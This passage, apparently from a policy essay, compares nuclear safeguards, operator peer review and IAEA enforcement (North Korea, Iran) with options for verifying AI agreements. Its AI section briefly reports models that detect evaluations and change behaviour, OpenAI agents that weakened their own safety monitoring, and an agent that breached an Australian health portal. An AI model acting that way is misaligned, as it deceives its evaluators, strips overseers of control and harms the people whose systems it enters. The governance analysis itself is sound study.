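| IAEA tool | Possible AI version | Feasibility | Main reason |
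|---|---|---|---|
| Database of public information | A public database of model releases, research, patents, chip shipments and leaks | High | Independent researchers could build it without anyone's permission |
| Voluntary reporting beyond legal duties | Developers publish more about their compute, safety tests and incidents | Medium | Developers already publish some of this, but they would have to agree to more |
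| Itemised list of nuclear material | A confidential list of all the hardware in each data centre | Low | No international body has the authority to demand it |

The ratings are one researcher's judgement of how easy each tool would be to introduce, not how much cheating it would catch. The easiest tool is probably the weakest check on a government that wants to hide something, because it depends on what other people have published or noticed. The hardware list gets a low rating for political reasons, since counting chips is not especially difficult once somebody has the right to see them.

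Krawec recommends combining public information, voluntary reports and outside inspection, as the IAEA does. She also suggests that an existing organisation such as the OECD could host research on verification while governments decide whether they want a treaty.

### The case for chips

Mauricio Baker made an early detailed case for verification in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023). He reviewed how governments had checked three kinds of nuclear agreement and drew lessons for AI development that uses thousands of specialised chips. He concluded that, with the right preparation, the foreseeable problems of verification would be no worse than those nuclear arms control had managed.

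Baker thought governments would need to develop affordable ways to check hardware without exposing secrets. He also thought they should set up an early, incomplete verification system with the authority to close its gaps quickly if political support grew. His conclusion depends on this work, most of which governments have not yet done. "Managed" is also a modest standard, since the problems counted as managed in nuclear verification include the failure in Iraq.

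A material balance works better for chips than for plutonium powder because chips can be counted individually. Inspectors could add a data centre's deliveries to its opening stock, then subtract the chips it had sold, scrapped or still held. If the operator was honest and careful, the result should be zero. Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) also treats locating chips as a central task, because AI development depends on them.

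A treaty would still need an equivalent of the significant quantity. Suppose it banned training runs above 10^26 operations, the threshold in California, New York and South Korea, and each chip did 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. About 8,000 chips could reach the limit in a year, so inspectors who checked once a year would need to notice if that many were missing. If they checked every month, they could tolerate more missing chips, because those chips would have less time to finish a run between checks.

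The dangerous number of chips would shrink over time. If developers learned to train an equally capable model with half the computing, it would drop to 4,000. The amount of plutonium needed for a bomb does not fall every year in this way. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) argues that governments should be able to halt very large training runs. It proposes that an expert panel regularly revise the limit, lowering it when tests show that developers can reach the same performance with less computing.

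Inspectors cannot tell what chips were used for by counting them. The same data centre could be used to answer customers' questions one month and to train a banned model the next. Baker, Kulp and colleagues identify six largely independent ways to check, including security features in the chips, separate monitoring devices attached to them, and protection for whistleblowers. If each method had a 50% chance of catching a violation, and the methods were fully independent, together they would catch about 98% of violations. The true figure would be lower if one failure, such as an incomplete list of data centres, affected several methods at once. Many of the devices have not yet been built or tested.

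Confidentiality is another obstacle, since a developer's training methods are valuable and governments may use the same chips for military work. Gomes suggests that chips could certify compliance locally without revealing what a model contains, and that an international body would audit only if someone disputed the result. Governments would still have to let the auditors in. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) makes the same point about the IAEA, which works with the consent of its members and cannot enforce its findings on its own.

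Inspectors might instead test the model directly, which would avoid the need for a changing compute limit. But a model, unlike a plutonium sample, can behave differently when it is being tested. Rost (2026) points out in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* that recent models can detect an evaluation and change their behaviour, and that full access to a model's parameters and training records does not solve this problem.

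### Software can be copied

Krawec notes that critics often reject an IAEA for AI, arguing that the two technologies differ too much. Their most serious technical objection is that software is intangible. Nuclear material is heavy, radioactive and hard to replace, but anyone with access to a model's parameters can copy them quickly and perfectly. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a handheld drive.

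Supporters of verification reply that chips and data centres are physical. A large training run needs thousands of advanced chips, a great deal of electricity and usually a building that satellites can see. Nuclear safeguards also focus on physical materials, because the knowledge of how to build a bomb is intangible. Inspectors monitor plutonium and uranium rather than trying to track every copy of a weapon design, which is useless without those materials.

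The reply is convincing for large training runs but less so after training, because the finished model is also intangible. Someone who steals a bomb design still needs plutonium, while someone who steals a model's parameters has a working model and needs only enough chips to run it.

A material balance would also miss the copying of a model. If someone secretly copied a model and left the original in place, the accounts would show nothing missing. Inspectors could watch a developer delete a model and still not know whether other copies existed.

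Chip inspections might still detect heavy use of a copied model. If one running copy needs 16 chips, an inspectorate that looked only for groups of at least 8,000 chips would probably notice 500 copies running at once but would miss a single copy. Adapting a model to a new task also generally takes far less computing than training it. A treaty that relied on chip counts could therefore limit who trains the most capable models and who runs them on a large scale, but it would have much less control over small-scale use.

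Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) think, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, that governments could verify several kinds of AI agreement, but that detailed rules for AI in mobile devices face severe political difficulties in sensitive areas such as weapons.

Users in many countries may already have copies of open-weight models before a treaty takes effect. A treaty could require strict protection of the parameters of models that developers keep private, which would make a first unauthorised copy less likely. None of these proposals gives inspectors a reliable way to find a copy that has already left the developer's control, or gives a government a way to prove that it does not have one.

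## How nuclear safety is shared without a common regulator

Each government licenses and regulates its own nuclear plants. IAEA inspectors can ask to see a country's plutonium, but they cannot order a government to repair a dangerous reactor. Countries and operators share incident reports, advice from their engineers, and written standards. Much of this cooperation began after the accidents at Three Mile Island in the United States in 1979 and Chernobyl in the Soviet Union in 1986.

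| Arrangement | Start | What participants do | What happens to those who ignore it |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA safety standards | 1958 | Governments agree on recommended rules and copy them into national law if they wish | Nothing, unless national law adopts them |
| INPO | 1979 | American operators evaluate and score one another's plants | Higher insurance costs, pressure on directors, suspension |
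| Notification and assistance conventions | 1986 | Governments report accidents that could affect other countries, and request or offer help | No set penalty |
| WANO | 1989 | Operators worldwide review one another's plants and report events | Mainly pressure from other operators |
| INES | 1990 | Governments rate accidents from 0 to 7 | Nothing |
| Convention on Nuclear Safety | 1994 | Governments report on their own safety and question one another | Criticism from other members |

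### American operators after Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania, and cooling water drained out of a reactor. The operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half of the fuel melted. Little radiation escaped. Eighteen months earlier the same kind of valve had stuck open at Davis-Besse, a plant in Ohio, where the operators made a similar mistake but noticed in time. No clear warning about the Davis-Besse incident had reached the operators at Three Mile Island.

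By the end of 1979, American electricity companies had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to learn from one another's mistakes. Every American company with a nuclear plant is now a member. According to the national regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), an INPO team visits each plant about every two years. A full review involves 18 to 25 experts, many from other companies' plants. They watch the crew handle simulated emergencies and examine subjects from fire protection to leadership. INPO then scores the plant from 1 to 5 against standards that often go beyond what the law requires.

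Members keep the reports confidential so that staff will speak frankly. But INPO gives copies to the companies' mutual insurer, and the findings affect members' premiums. If a company does not fix a serious problem, INPO can go to its chief executive, then to its directors, and finally suspend its membership. INPO also ensures that the NRC learns of any breach of federal rules that the company has not reported.

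INPO needed time to gain this authority. Some members challenged it in its first five years, according to a 2011 presentation published by CSIS, an American think tank. In 1987 the NRC shut down the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that operators had slept on duty. INPO had criticised the plant for years with little effect. After the shutdown, it told the company's directors that senior management was to blame, and the company's two top executives left.

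American plants improved. They had 12 full-scale control-room simulators for training in 1979 and 71 by 1988. The average plant produced less than 60% of its maximum output around 1980 and about 90% from the early 2000s. INPO cannot take all the credit, because the NRC also tightened its rules after the accident. Changes in ownership may also have helped. Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, found that safety improved after utilities sold about half of the country's reactors to companies whose prices were not regulated. Other researchers later found a much smaller effect, which was not statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009.

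INPO also failed to prevent a near miss at Davis-Besse, the plant whose earlier warning had gone astray. In 2002 workers there found that leaking acid had eaten almost through the reactor's steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold the pressure. INPO's confidential report blamed managers for putting production ahead of safety and warned that other companies might be doing the same. The public learned of these findings only because someone leaked the report to the New York Times, according to Ideastream Public Media (2002).

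### Warnings after Chernobyl

When a reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986, the Soviet Union told no other country. Two days later radiation alarms went off at a power station in Sweden, more than 1,000 km away, and Swedish officials asked Moscow for an explanation. Moscow announced the accident that evening.

Governments adopted two conventions at the IAEA in September 1986. The first requires a country that has an accident to notify "forthwith" any country the accident might affect, directly or through the IAEA, and to share what it knows about the cause and the radioactive release. The second lets a country ask for experts and equipment, though others may decline to send them.

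The duty to notify has no deadline in hours and no penalty for breaching it, and the country that has the accident judges whether it could matter to other countries. Even so, officials now have a procedure to follow in an emergency. The NRC and its foreign counterparts practise sending notifications in regular exercises, and the United States has separate agreements on prompt notification with Canada and Mexico.

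The IAEA and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency introduced the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES) in 1990 to help the public understand how serious an event was. The scale runs from level 1 to level 7, and each level is about ten times as severe as the one below it. Three Mile Island is rated level 5, and Chernobyl and Fukushima are rated level 7.

Each country rates its own accidents on INES, and early ratings can be far too low. Japan first rated the worst-hit Fukushima reactors at level 4, then at 5, and raised the accident to 7 a month after it began. Level 7, the highest, also covers accidents of very different sizes, since Japanese officials estimated at the time that Fukushima had released about a tenth as much radiation as Chernobyl. The scale is therefore more useful for explaining an accident afterwards than for deciding whom to evacuate.

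### Operators review one another worldwide

Chernobyl also led nuclear operators to found the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) in 1989, with members on both sides of the Cold War. Its teams have completed more than 1,000 reviews. Since Fukushima, WANO has aimed to review each plant every four years, with a follow-up after two. Each review ends with a confidential score, according to Nuclear Plant Journal (2018).

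A plant can decline a lot in four years, so WANO now also collects about 60 measures from more than 400 reactors every quarter. World Nuclear News' *WANO rolls out new enhanced monitoring initiative* gives the example of a growing maintenance backlog, which can be an early sign of trouble.

Blandford and May argue in a research paper that minor incidents and near-accidents can reveal how to avoid larger ones. But an operator that reports many of them may look worse than one that hides them. According to NS Energy, WANO used to have "silent units", reactors that never reported any events, but said about a decade ago that none remained. WANO keeps its detailed lessons confidential, so outsiders must largely rely on its account of what operators have learned.

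Rival countries take part in this exchange. INPO runs WANO's regional centre in Atlanta. The centre's members include two Chinese state companies, and INPO has helped them start new reactors since 2019. But the NRC reports that increasingly complex American export controls have reduced how much INPO shares with WANO.

### Governments question one another

WANO's members are companies, while the Convention on Nuclear Safety, in force since 1996, applies to the governments that regulate them. Countries that join the convention must assess the safety of their plants, plan for emergencies and keep their regulator separate from the bodies that promote nuclear power. The convention does not set detailed design rules.

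Roughly every three years, each member writes a report on its own plants and regulator. The others read it and send written questions. Members then meet in Vienna for two weeks, where groups of countries discuss each report and agree on what the country does well and what it should improve.

The Convention on Nuclear Safety had 98 members at its April 2026 meeting, 37 of which had nuclear power plants that were running, under construction or permanently shut. Its *Summary Report* (2026) records 5,481 written questions, an average of about 64 for each of the 85 members that submitted a report. Members answered all but 79. The groups identified 164 challenges and made 57 suggestions. Switzerland's regulator, ENSI (2026), said the country received one challenge, which was to keep enough technical experts in the long term.

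Participation was uneven. Thirteen members sent no report, though this matters less because none of them runs a nuclear power plant. Another 11 sent theirs late, including China, which has one of the world's largest reactor fleets. Thirty-three asked no questions, including Mexico, which has two reactors.

The groups also write their findings by consensus, which gives the country under review a chance to soften them. Groups judged similar matters differently. Only 12 reports were on the IAEA's public website at the time of the meeting. The process works best for a government that already wants to find its weaknesses.

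### Advice that operators followed and advice that Japan ignored

IAEA analysts looked at 35 follow-up visits that the agency's safety review teams made to plants between 2012 and 2018, usually about 18 months after the main review. They found that operators had resolved more than 95% of the findings or were making satisfactory progress on them.

This is good evidence that plants act on the advice they ask for, but weaker evidence about nuclear plants in general, since an operator that invites a review and then a follow-up is probably more willing than most to change. The IAEA was also judging its own programme, and it counted unfinished work as a success if progress was satisfactory. A high rate could partly mean that reviewers choose problems operators can fix easily.

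WANO's *Peer Review* reports that after Fukushima, managers at the Ohi plant in Japan were so busy meeting new safety rules that they managed other risks less well, including those while a reactor was shut down. A WANO team noticed this in 2015, and the managers changed their practices. The example comes from WANO itself, but it shows that a visiting engineer can notice problems that a check against the rules might miss.

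An IAEA team had made a similar visit to Japan's regulator in 2007, before the accident. The team commended changes to the country's laws and institutions, according to a later IAEA account. It also raised problems with inspections, but Japan never acted on them, a Japanese regulator said in *IAEA: Japan nuclear regulation should improve skills, law* (2016). The government did not ask for a follow-up review.

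On 11 March 2011, a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi plant and cut its power, and three reactors melted down. The plant's operator had calculated in 2008 that a wave could exceed 15 metres, far above the plant's defences, but did not tell the regulator until four days before the disaster. The 2007 team had examined Japan's regulatory system, not its sea walls, so better inspections might not have prevented the accident. But a stronger regulator would have been more likely to demand the operator's calculation and act on it.

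### The failed attempt to add binding design rules

In December 2013 Switzerland proposed an amendment to the Convention on Nuclear Safety. It would have required countries to design new plants to prevent accidents and, if one happened, to avoid releases that contaminate land for a long time. Countries would also have had to identify and make improvements at existing plants with the same aims, which could have meant expensive rebuilding.

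The United States, which generates the most nuclear power, and Russia, the largest exporter of reactors, both opposed the proposed amendment. Diplomats told Bloomberg, in a story carried by Swissinfo, that the two countries worked together against it despite their dispute over Ukraine. Opponents argued that national parliaments would take too long to ratify an amendment, according to The Japan Times (2015). This was a real difficulty, because three-quarters of the members had to ratify the amendment, and it would then have bound only the countries that had ratified it. Rafael Grossi of Argentina, who chaired the talks and now heads the IAEA, warned against a "two tiered" system.

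On 9 February 2015 the members gave up on the amendment and unanimously adopted the Vienna Declaration on Nuclear Safety. The IAEA's *Summary Report* (2015) contains both texts.

| | Swiss amendment | Vienna Declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Binding on countries that ratify it | Political commitment, to guide countries "as appropriate" |
| New plants | Must be designed to avoid releases that cause long-term contamination | Are to be designed to limit such releases, and to avoid early or very large ones |
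| Existing plants | The same aims apply | Regular assessments, and improvements that are "reasonably practicable or achievable" |
| Follow-up | Review under the convention | Review under the convention |

Switzerland's chief nuclear regulator, Hans Wanner, said in Bloomberg's *Swiss Abandon Nuclear-Safety Push Amid U.S.-Russian Opposition* that the initiative had not achieved its goal of improving safety worldwide. In his own agency's press release, ENSI's *International community adopts Swiss idea for improving nuclear power plant safety*, he called the declaration a success. Both statements are defensible. Other governments can now ask in each review whether a country is following the declaration, which members reaffirmed in April 2026, but nobody can require a country to rebuild a plant.

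In 2014 the European Union went further on its own and wrote similar safety objectives into binding law for its members, whose governments already accepted common legislation and a common court.

### Germany and France

Shared reviews did not lead countries to accept the same risk. Three months after Fukushima, Germany's parliament voted to close all the country's nuclear power stations by the end of 2022. An expert commission had found that German plants were better protected against flooding and loss of power than Fukushima had been. A separate commission on ethics still recommended closure within ten years, arguing that Germany had less dangerous ways to produce electricity. Chancellor Angela Merkel, who had extended the plants' lives months earlier, said an accident in a country as technically advanced as Japan had changed her view of the remaining risk.

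France gets about two-thirds of its electricity from nuclear power. After Fukushima, its regulator let the plants keep running but required emergency power and cooling equipment that could survive extreme events. The operator also set up a team to bring pumps and generators to any plant within 24 hours. In 2022, President Emmanuel Macron announced plans for at least six new reactors.

Germany and France belonged to the same conventions, followed the same European safety laws and took part in the same European tests after the Fukushima accident. In terms of the decision rule above, Germany gave potential harm more weight than France did, and France had more to lose by giving up the benefit. Germany also had a large anti-nuclear movement and had already passed a phase-out law in 2002, so Fukushima was not the only reason for its decision. The two countries could exchange information about faulty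 pumps without agreeing on whether to keep using nuclear power.

### One reactor design, several licences

A company with a licence for a reactor in one country must apply again to build it in another. Countries differ in their earthquake and flood risks, the temperature of their cooling water, their engineering codes and the way their regulators judge a design. American rules set many specific requirements, while under British law the company must show that it has reduced risk as far as is reasonably practicable. Regulators are also reluctant to rely on a foreign decision because the public will hold its own government responsible if the reactor fails.

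National regulators can cooperate on a reactor design without agreeing on every requirement. In 2009 the British, Finnish and French regulators jointly told the makers of the EPR, a large French-designed reactor, to separate the systems that run the reactor from those that shut it down in an emergency. The makers had to take the complaint seriously because three customers' regulators shared it. But the regulators did not all accept the same solution. Britain required an extra backup system without computers, which France did not.

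Regulators have examined several new designs together since 2006 through a programme hosted by the Nuclear Energy Agency. American and Canadian officials have jointly reviewed parts of one small reactor. In September 2025 Britain and the United States agreed to make more use of each other's assessments, aiming to cut licensing from as much as four years to about two. Such arrangements save regulators from repeating each other's calculations, but each country still makes its own decision.

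Regulators have taken the same approach to AI inside nuclear plants. In September 2024 the British, American and Canadian regulators published *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*, a joint paper with no legal force. They advise developers to consider how much an AI system can do without human approval and how serious a failure would be. A program that sorts maintenance records needs less scrutiny than one that controls a safety valve. The paper also notes that engineers have no accepted way to calculate how often an AI component will fail, so a plant must be designed to stay safe when one does.

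Some officials want to adopt AI faster. At an IAEA meeting in December 2025, an American energy official showed a slide with a forecast of less than 5% human intervention in normal operation, according to 404 Media's *Atoms for Algorithms*. Sofia Guerra, a nuclear safety specialist who attended, worried that small AI errors could cascade and that staff could lose the skills to step in. The members of the Convention on Nuclear Safety agreed in April that human oversight was essential for checking such systems, but did not say how much oversight a plant needs.

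### Safety help between rivals

A country can gain from making its enemy's technology safer, since an accidental nuclear launch would hurt both. But explaining how a safety device works may reveal secrets about the weapon it protects. In *Keep your enemies safer* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding studied how the United States helped the Soviet Union, Russia and China with nuclear safety. His main finding, as Hatz summarises it in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), is that the more complex the technology, the more closely the two sides' engineers must work together and the more trust they need.

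In 1962, an American official gave a public speech describing the basic idea of coded locks that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons, partly so that the Soviet Union would copy it. The speech gave away little because Soviet engineers could design their own locks. When China asked for help with such locks in the 1990s, American officials refused because the details could have revealed too much about American weapons.

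If the same holds for AI, the United States and China would need little trust to share a list of dangerous behaviours to test for, or to use their planned incident channel. Help with a safeguard built deep into a model would be harder, because engineers might have to reveal how they trained the model. Ding's cases are few and mostly concern weapons, so they can guide which kinds of help to try first but cannot support a prediction.

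### AI incidents and outside assessors

AI companies have begun to publish accounts of their own failures. OpenAI had disclosed 19 cases of its agents misbehaving by 16 October 2026, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. Four days later, the company described two recent cases in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring, according to ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*.

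These reports serve some of the same purposes for AI that event reports serve for nuclear operators, and unlike WANO's, they are public. But each company chooses what to publish, and one that publishes nothing may look safer. AI also has no widely used counterpart to INES, so readers cannot easily tell whether 19 cases from one company are worse than two from another.

Notification of AI incidents across borders is much less developed. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The Australian government learned of it only in September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

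The harm was tiny compared with Chernobyl's, but Australia learned of the incident only after about three months. Sweden learned of Chernobyl after two days and had its own radiation detectors. A government whose computers an AI agent has entered may not know unless its security staff notice or the developer reports it. Laws such as California's do not require anyone to warn a foreign government, but an AI version of the 1986 notification convention could require the developer's government to do so. It would need a clear threshold for notification, because attempted intrusions are far more common than reactor accidents.

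Two companies have also let outside assessors work inside their laboratories. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic said it had given employee-like access to six staff of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI described agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). These organizations publish independently within an agreed scope, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

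| | INPO reviewers | Embedded AI assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Who they are | INPO staff and engineers from other operators | Staff of outside research organisations |
| Which companies they cover | Every American nuclear operator | Companies that invite them |
| Who sees the findings | The company, its insurer and, for breaches of federal rules, the regulator | The public, apart from redactions |
| What can follow from a bad report | Higher premiums, pressure on directors, suspension | Mainly bad publicity |

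The AI assessors are more open than INPO but have less power. The NRC has stationed its own inspectors at American nuclear plants since the late 1970s, and the law gives them access even if the company dislikes their findings. METR's access, by contrast, depends on an agreement with the company it examines.

### Does private ownership make AI different?

Private companies owned most American reactors, including Three Mile Island, and created INPO. Yet a common objection in the 43 works Hatz reviewed, which draw on nuclear history for lessons about AI, is that private companies dominate AI, whereas governments controlled nuclear technology from the beginning. This is true of bombs but much less so of power stations.

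US nuclear companies cooperated because an accident at one plant could ruin the others. The clean-up at Three Mile Island cost about $1 billion and left the plant's owner close to bankruptcy, and public opposition to other companies' reactors grew. In a Nuclear Regulatory Commission document, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) says that companies accept peer review partly because they recognize that each company's actions affect all of them. Joseph Rees named his history of INPO, *Hostages of Each Other*, after this idea.

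American law also makes the companies share the cost of an accident. Suppose one causes $5 billion in damage to the public. The plant's own insurance pays the first $500 million. The owners of all roughly 95 reactors must then split the other $4.5 billion, about $47 million per reactor. The law caps this share at about $158 million per reactor. The blogger Jack Devanney, a harsh critic of the NRC, thinks this shared liability drove the companies to found INPO. It probably contributed, but the rule dated from 1975 and the companies acted only after Three Mile Island, so the accident and the fear of stricter regulation mattered at least as much.

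Private ownership is therefore a weak objection by itself, but AI companies have less reason to police one another. No law makes Google pay for an accident at OpenAI. Customers who lose faith in one chatbot can switch to a competitor's, while a household usually could not choose which nuclear plant supplied its electricity. Most American nuclear companies also had local monopolies in 1979, so they could share a better maintenance method without losing customers. They kept sharing after some began to compete, but AI developers compete over the methods that a reviewer would need to see.

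One AI company's failure may harm the others more through reputation than through liability. If Australia responds to the Medicare breach with stricter rules for all AI agents, OpenAI's competitors will have to follow them. Governments could make companies more dependent on one another's safety by requiring them to join an insurance pool like the nuclear industry's. Members would then have a financial reason to demand inspections of one another.

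The oil industry considered a similar step after the Deepwater Horizon disaster of 2010, when an explosion on a drilling rig killed 11 people and caused a huge spill in the Gulf of Mexico. Bill Reilly, who led the official inquiry, said any institute modelled on INPO would have to supplement strong federal regulation, according to Claims Journal (2010). His commission wanted such an institute to be independent of the industry's lobby group, the American Petroleum Institute, which set up its own safety centre in 2011. INPO, by contrast, avoids campaigning for nuclear power to protect its credibility.

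INPO now has trouble recruiting new nuclear companies, many of them founded by technology entrepreneurs. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) found that only one of nine companies in a government programme for new reactors had joined INPO's scheme for suppliers. An adviser to one of the others said it was too early to commit because the NRC had not settled its rules for very small reactors. The NRC also plans to inspect existing plants less often, which its chairman justifies partly by citing the industry's strong safety culture. Companies that had lived through Three Mile Island built that culture, but most of the newcomers have never run a reactor.

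## What happens when a state breaks the rules

A country that has accepted IAEA safeguards is legally bound to let inspectors check its nuclear material. If it cheats or refuses, the agency can withdraw its own help and suspend the country's rights as an IAEA member. Anything stronger, such as sanctions, depends on other governments.

### From a finding to a penalty

*Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance* describes the procedure in Article XII.C of the IAEA Statute. Inspectors report a breach to the IAEA's Director General, who passes the report to the Board of Governors, a body of 35 governments. The Board decides whether the breach amounts to "non-compliance". If so, it calls on the country to correct the problem and reports the case to all IAEA members, the UN General Assembly and the Security Council.

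The Security Council can demand that the country comply, impose sanctions or authorise force. Each of these requires nine of its 15 votes and no veto from its five permanent members, which are also the NPT's five nuclear-weapon states. Other governments then have to apply any sanctions.

The research centre VCDNP (2022) counted six cases of non-compliance up to 2022.

| Country | Board's finding | Problem | What followed |
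|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq | 1991 | Secret weapons programme | Inspectors dismantled it after Iraq lost a war |
| Romania | 1992 | Plutonium experiment under the former dictatorship | No penalty; the new government had asked the IAEA to investigate |
| North Korea | 1993 | Signs of undeclared plutonium, and refusal of an inspection | A freeze, withdrawal from the NPT, then nuclear tests |
| Libya | 2004 | Secret enrichment programme | No penalty; Libya had already agreed to give it up |
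| Iran | 2005 | Years of undeclared nuclear work | Sanctions from 2006 and a deal in 2015 |
| Syria | 2011 | Undeclared reactor, which Israel had bombed in 2007 | The Security Council took no action |

Romania and Libya were already cooperating, and Iraq had been defeated. The other three countries tested the procedure hardest. Their governments resisted and had some protection from a permanent member of the Council.

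### North Korea

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but did not accept safeguards until 1992. It then declared about 90 grams of plutonium, which it said it had separated once. IAEA samples suggested that it had separated plutonium several times and so probably had more. Inspectors asked to see two sites that seemed to hold nuclear waste, which might have settled the matter, but North Korea refused, according to the IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards*.

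In February 1993 the IAEA's Director General demanded a special inspection. North Korea refused again, and in March it announced that it would leave the NPT. On 1 April the IAEA's Board found North Korea in non-compliance and reported it to the Security Council, and said the agency could not verify that no nuclear material had gone into weapons. The Council called on North Korea to comply but imposed no penalty, and China, North Korea's ally, abstained from the vote.

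North Korea suspended its withdrawal a day before it would have taken effect. In October 1994 it signed the Agreed Framework with the United States, agreeing to freeze its existing programme under IAEA verification and eventually dismantle the frozen plants. In return it was to get two power reactors and regular deliveries of fuel oil. The freeze on plutonium production lasted about eight years.

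The deal collapsed in late 2002, after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea expelled the inspectors, and on 10 January 2003 it again announced its withdrawal from the NPT. It claimed that one more day's notice was enough because it had already given the rest of the three months' notice in 1993. The Board reported the country to the Security Council a second time, but the Council did not impose broad sanctions until October 2006, days after North Korea's first nuclear test.

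Inspectors found the discrepancy 14 years before the test. Their warning gave other governments time to negotiate a freeze, but they could not agree what to do when it ended.

North Korea has tested five more devices since, most recently in 2017. The sanctions have lost much of their international support. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN expert panel that monitored them. The EU (2026) told the IAEA Board in September that North Korea was expanding one enrichment plant and had opened another, and that Russian officials now call North Korea's disarmament a "closed issue". Britain accuses Russia of using North Korean missiles in Ukraine. If that is true, Russia has a strong reason to protect its supplier.

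### Iran and the 2015 deal

In 2002 an exile group revealed secret nuclear sites in Iran. The Board reported Iran to the Security Council in 2006, which demanded that Iran stop enriching uranium and imposed sanctions. According to *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* (Wasil, 2024), the sanctions led to negotiations. In 2015 Iran and six powers agreed on the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action. Iran would enrich uranium to no more than 3.67% and accept extensive inspections in return for relief from sanctions. The limits were meant to keep Iran about a year away from having enough material for a bomb, an interval known as its "breakout time".

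The United States left the deal in 2018, although the IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to its main limits. The first Trump administration argued that the agreement gave Iran too much and allowed too little inspection. It reimposed American sanctions, and Iran began to exceed the limits a year later. In February 2021 Iran stopped carrying out its nuclear commitments under the deal, though it remained bound by its ordinary safeguards agreement.

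By June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60%. That was about ten significant quantities, or enough for about ten bombs if Iran enriched it further.

### The strikes and the lost uranium

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA Board found Iran in non-compliance because it had not explained uranium traces at undeclared sites. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States joined nine days later. The Security Council had not authorised either country to use force. The IAEA withdrew all its inspectors by the end of the month for their safety.

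Inspectors have since returned to the undamaged power station at Bushehr, but Iran has not let them into the bombed enrichment plants. In a report on 13 November 2026, the IAEA said it could not conclude that Iran had kept its declared material in peaceful use, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. The agency believes that more than 200 kg of the uranium enriched to 60% remains at one site. It aims to detect missing highly enriched uranium within a month, but it has been unable to check this stock for nearly 18 months.

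In November, Iran, Russia and China said that full inspections could resume only after attacks and threats ended and Iran had guarantees against new ones, according to *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections* (Israel National News). The United States, Britain, France and Germany replied that no country may suspend its safeguards agreement on its own.

Danger may explain some of the delay at bombed sites, but it is a weaker explanation for Iran's other refusals. The IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, told the Security Council in October that Iran was also withholding access to facilities that had not been attacked, as Anews' *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant IAEA access* (2026) reports. Iran could also declare its remaining uranium before it admits any inspectors.

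### Sanctions that some powers do not recognise

The negotiators of the 2015 deal had tried to prevent a veto from protecting Iran. Under their "snapback" procedure, any participant could report a serious breach, and the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council passed a resolution to keep them lifted. A permanent member that wanted the sanctions back could veto that resolution, and members friendly to Iran could not use their vetoes to stop the sanctions from returning.

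Britain, France and Germany used the procedure in August 2025. A resolution to continue sanctions relief got four votes in favour and nine against, so it failed even without a veto. The UN considers the sanctions restored from 27 September 2025. They freeze Iranian assets abroad and ban arms deals, among other measures.

Russia and China say the sanctions never returned. They argue that the Western powers lost the right to use snapback by breaking the deal themselves, citing the American withdrawal. They have also kept the committee that oversees the sanctions from meeting, according to Arab News' *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council*. On 17 September 2026 they vetoed another year for its expert panel, whose members they had never let the UN appoint.

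Eight days earlier, the IAEA Board had voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council, 15 months after finding it in non-compliance. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group, a research organisation, called the step "an exercise in futility" because Russia and China could block any new penalty (Khaleej Times, *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'*, 2026).

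### The war of 2026

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, and a ceasefire followed in April. In June, American officials read out a draft memorandum under which Iran would at least dilute its enriched uranium and the United States would waive some sanctions, according to AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war, ease sanctions* (2026). The agreement soon broke down in a dispute over who controls the Strait of Hormuz, the sea route that used to carry about a fifth of the world's oil.

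Reports differ on how much the new war has affected nuclear sites. Hürriyet Daily News reports that some have been hit, while The Times of Israel's *US, European powers press Iran to end ‘stonewalling’ on nuclear site inspections* (2026) reports no major American or Israeli strikes on them since June 2025. Both reports can be true if the later strikes were small.

In early December no settlement to the war was in sight. The US Navy was blockading Iranian ports, and Iran said the strait would stay closed until the other side met seven conditions. On 1 December President Trump said, "We don't think we need an agreement any longer." Three days later he said it would "make sense" for Israel to resume its strikes once it had a new government, according to CBS News' *Live Updates*.

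The bombing badly damaged Iran's enrichment plants and so may have delayed a bomb, but it also ended the inspections that would show how long the delay is.

### The wider treaty system

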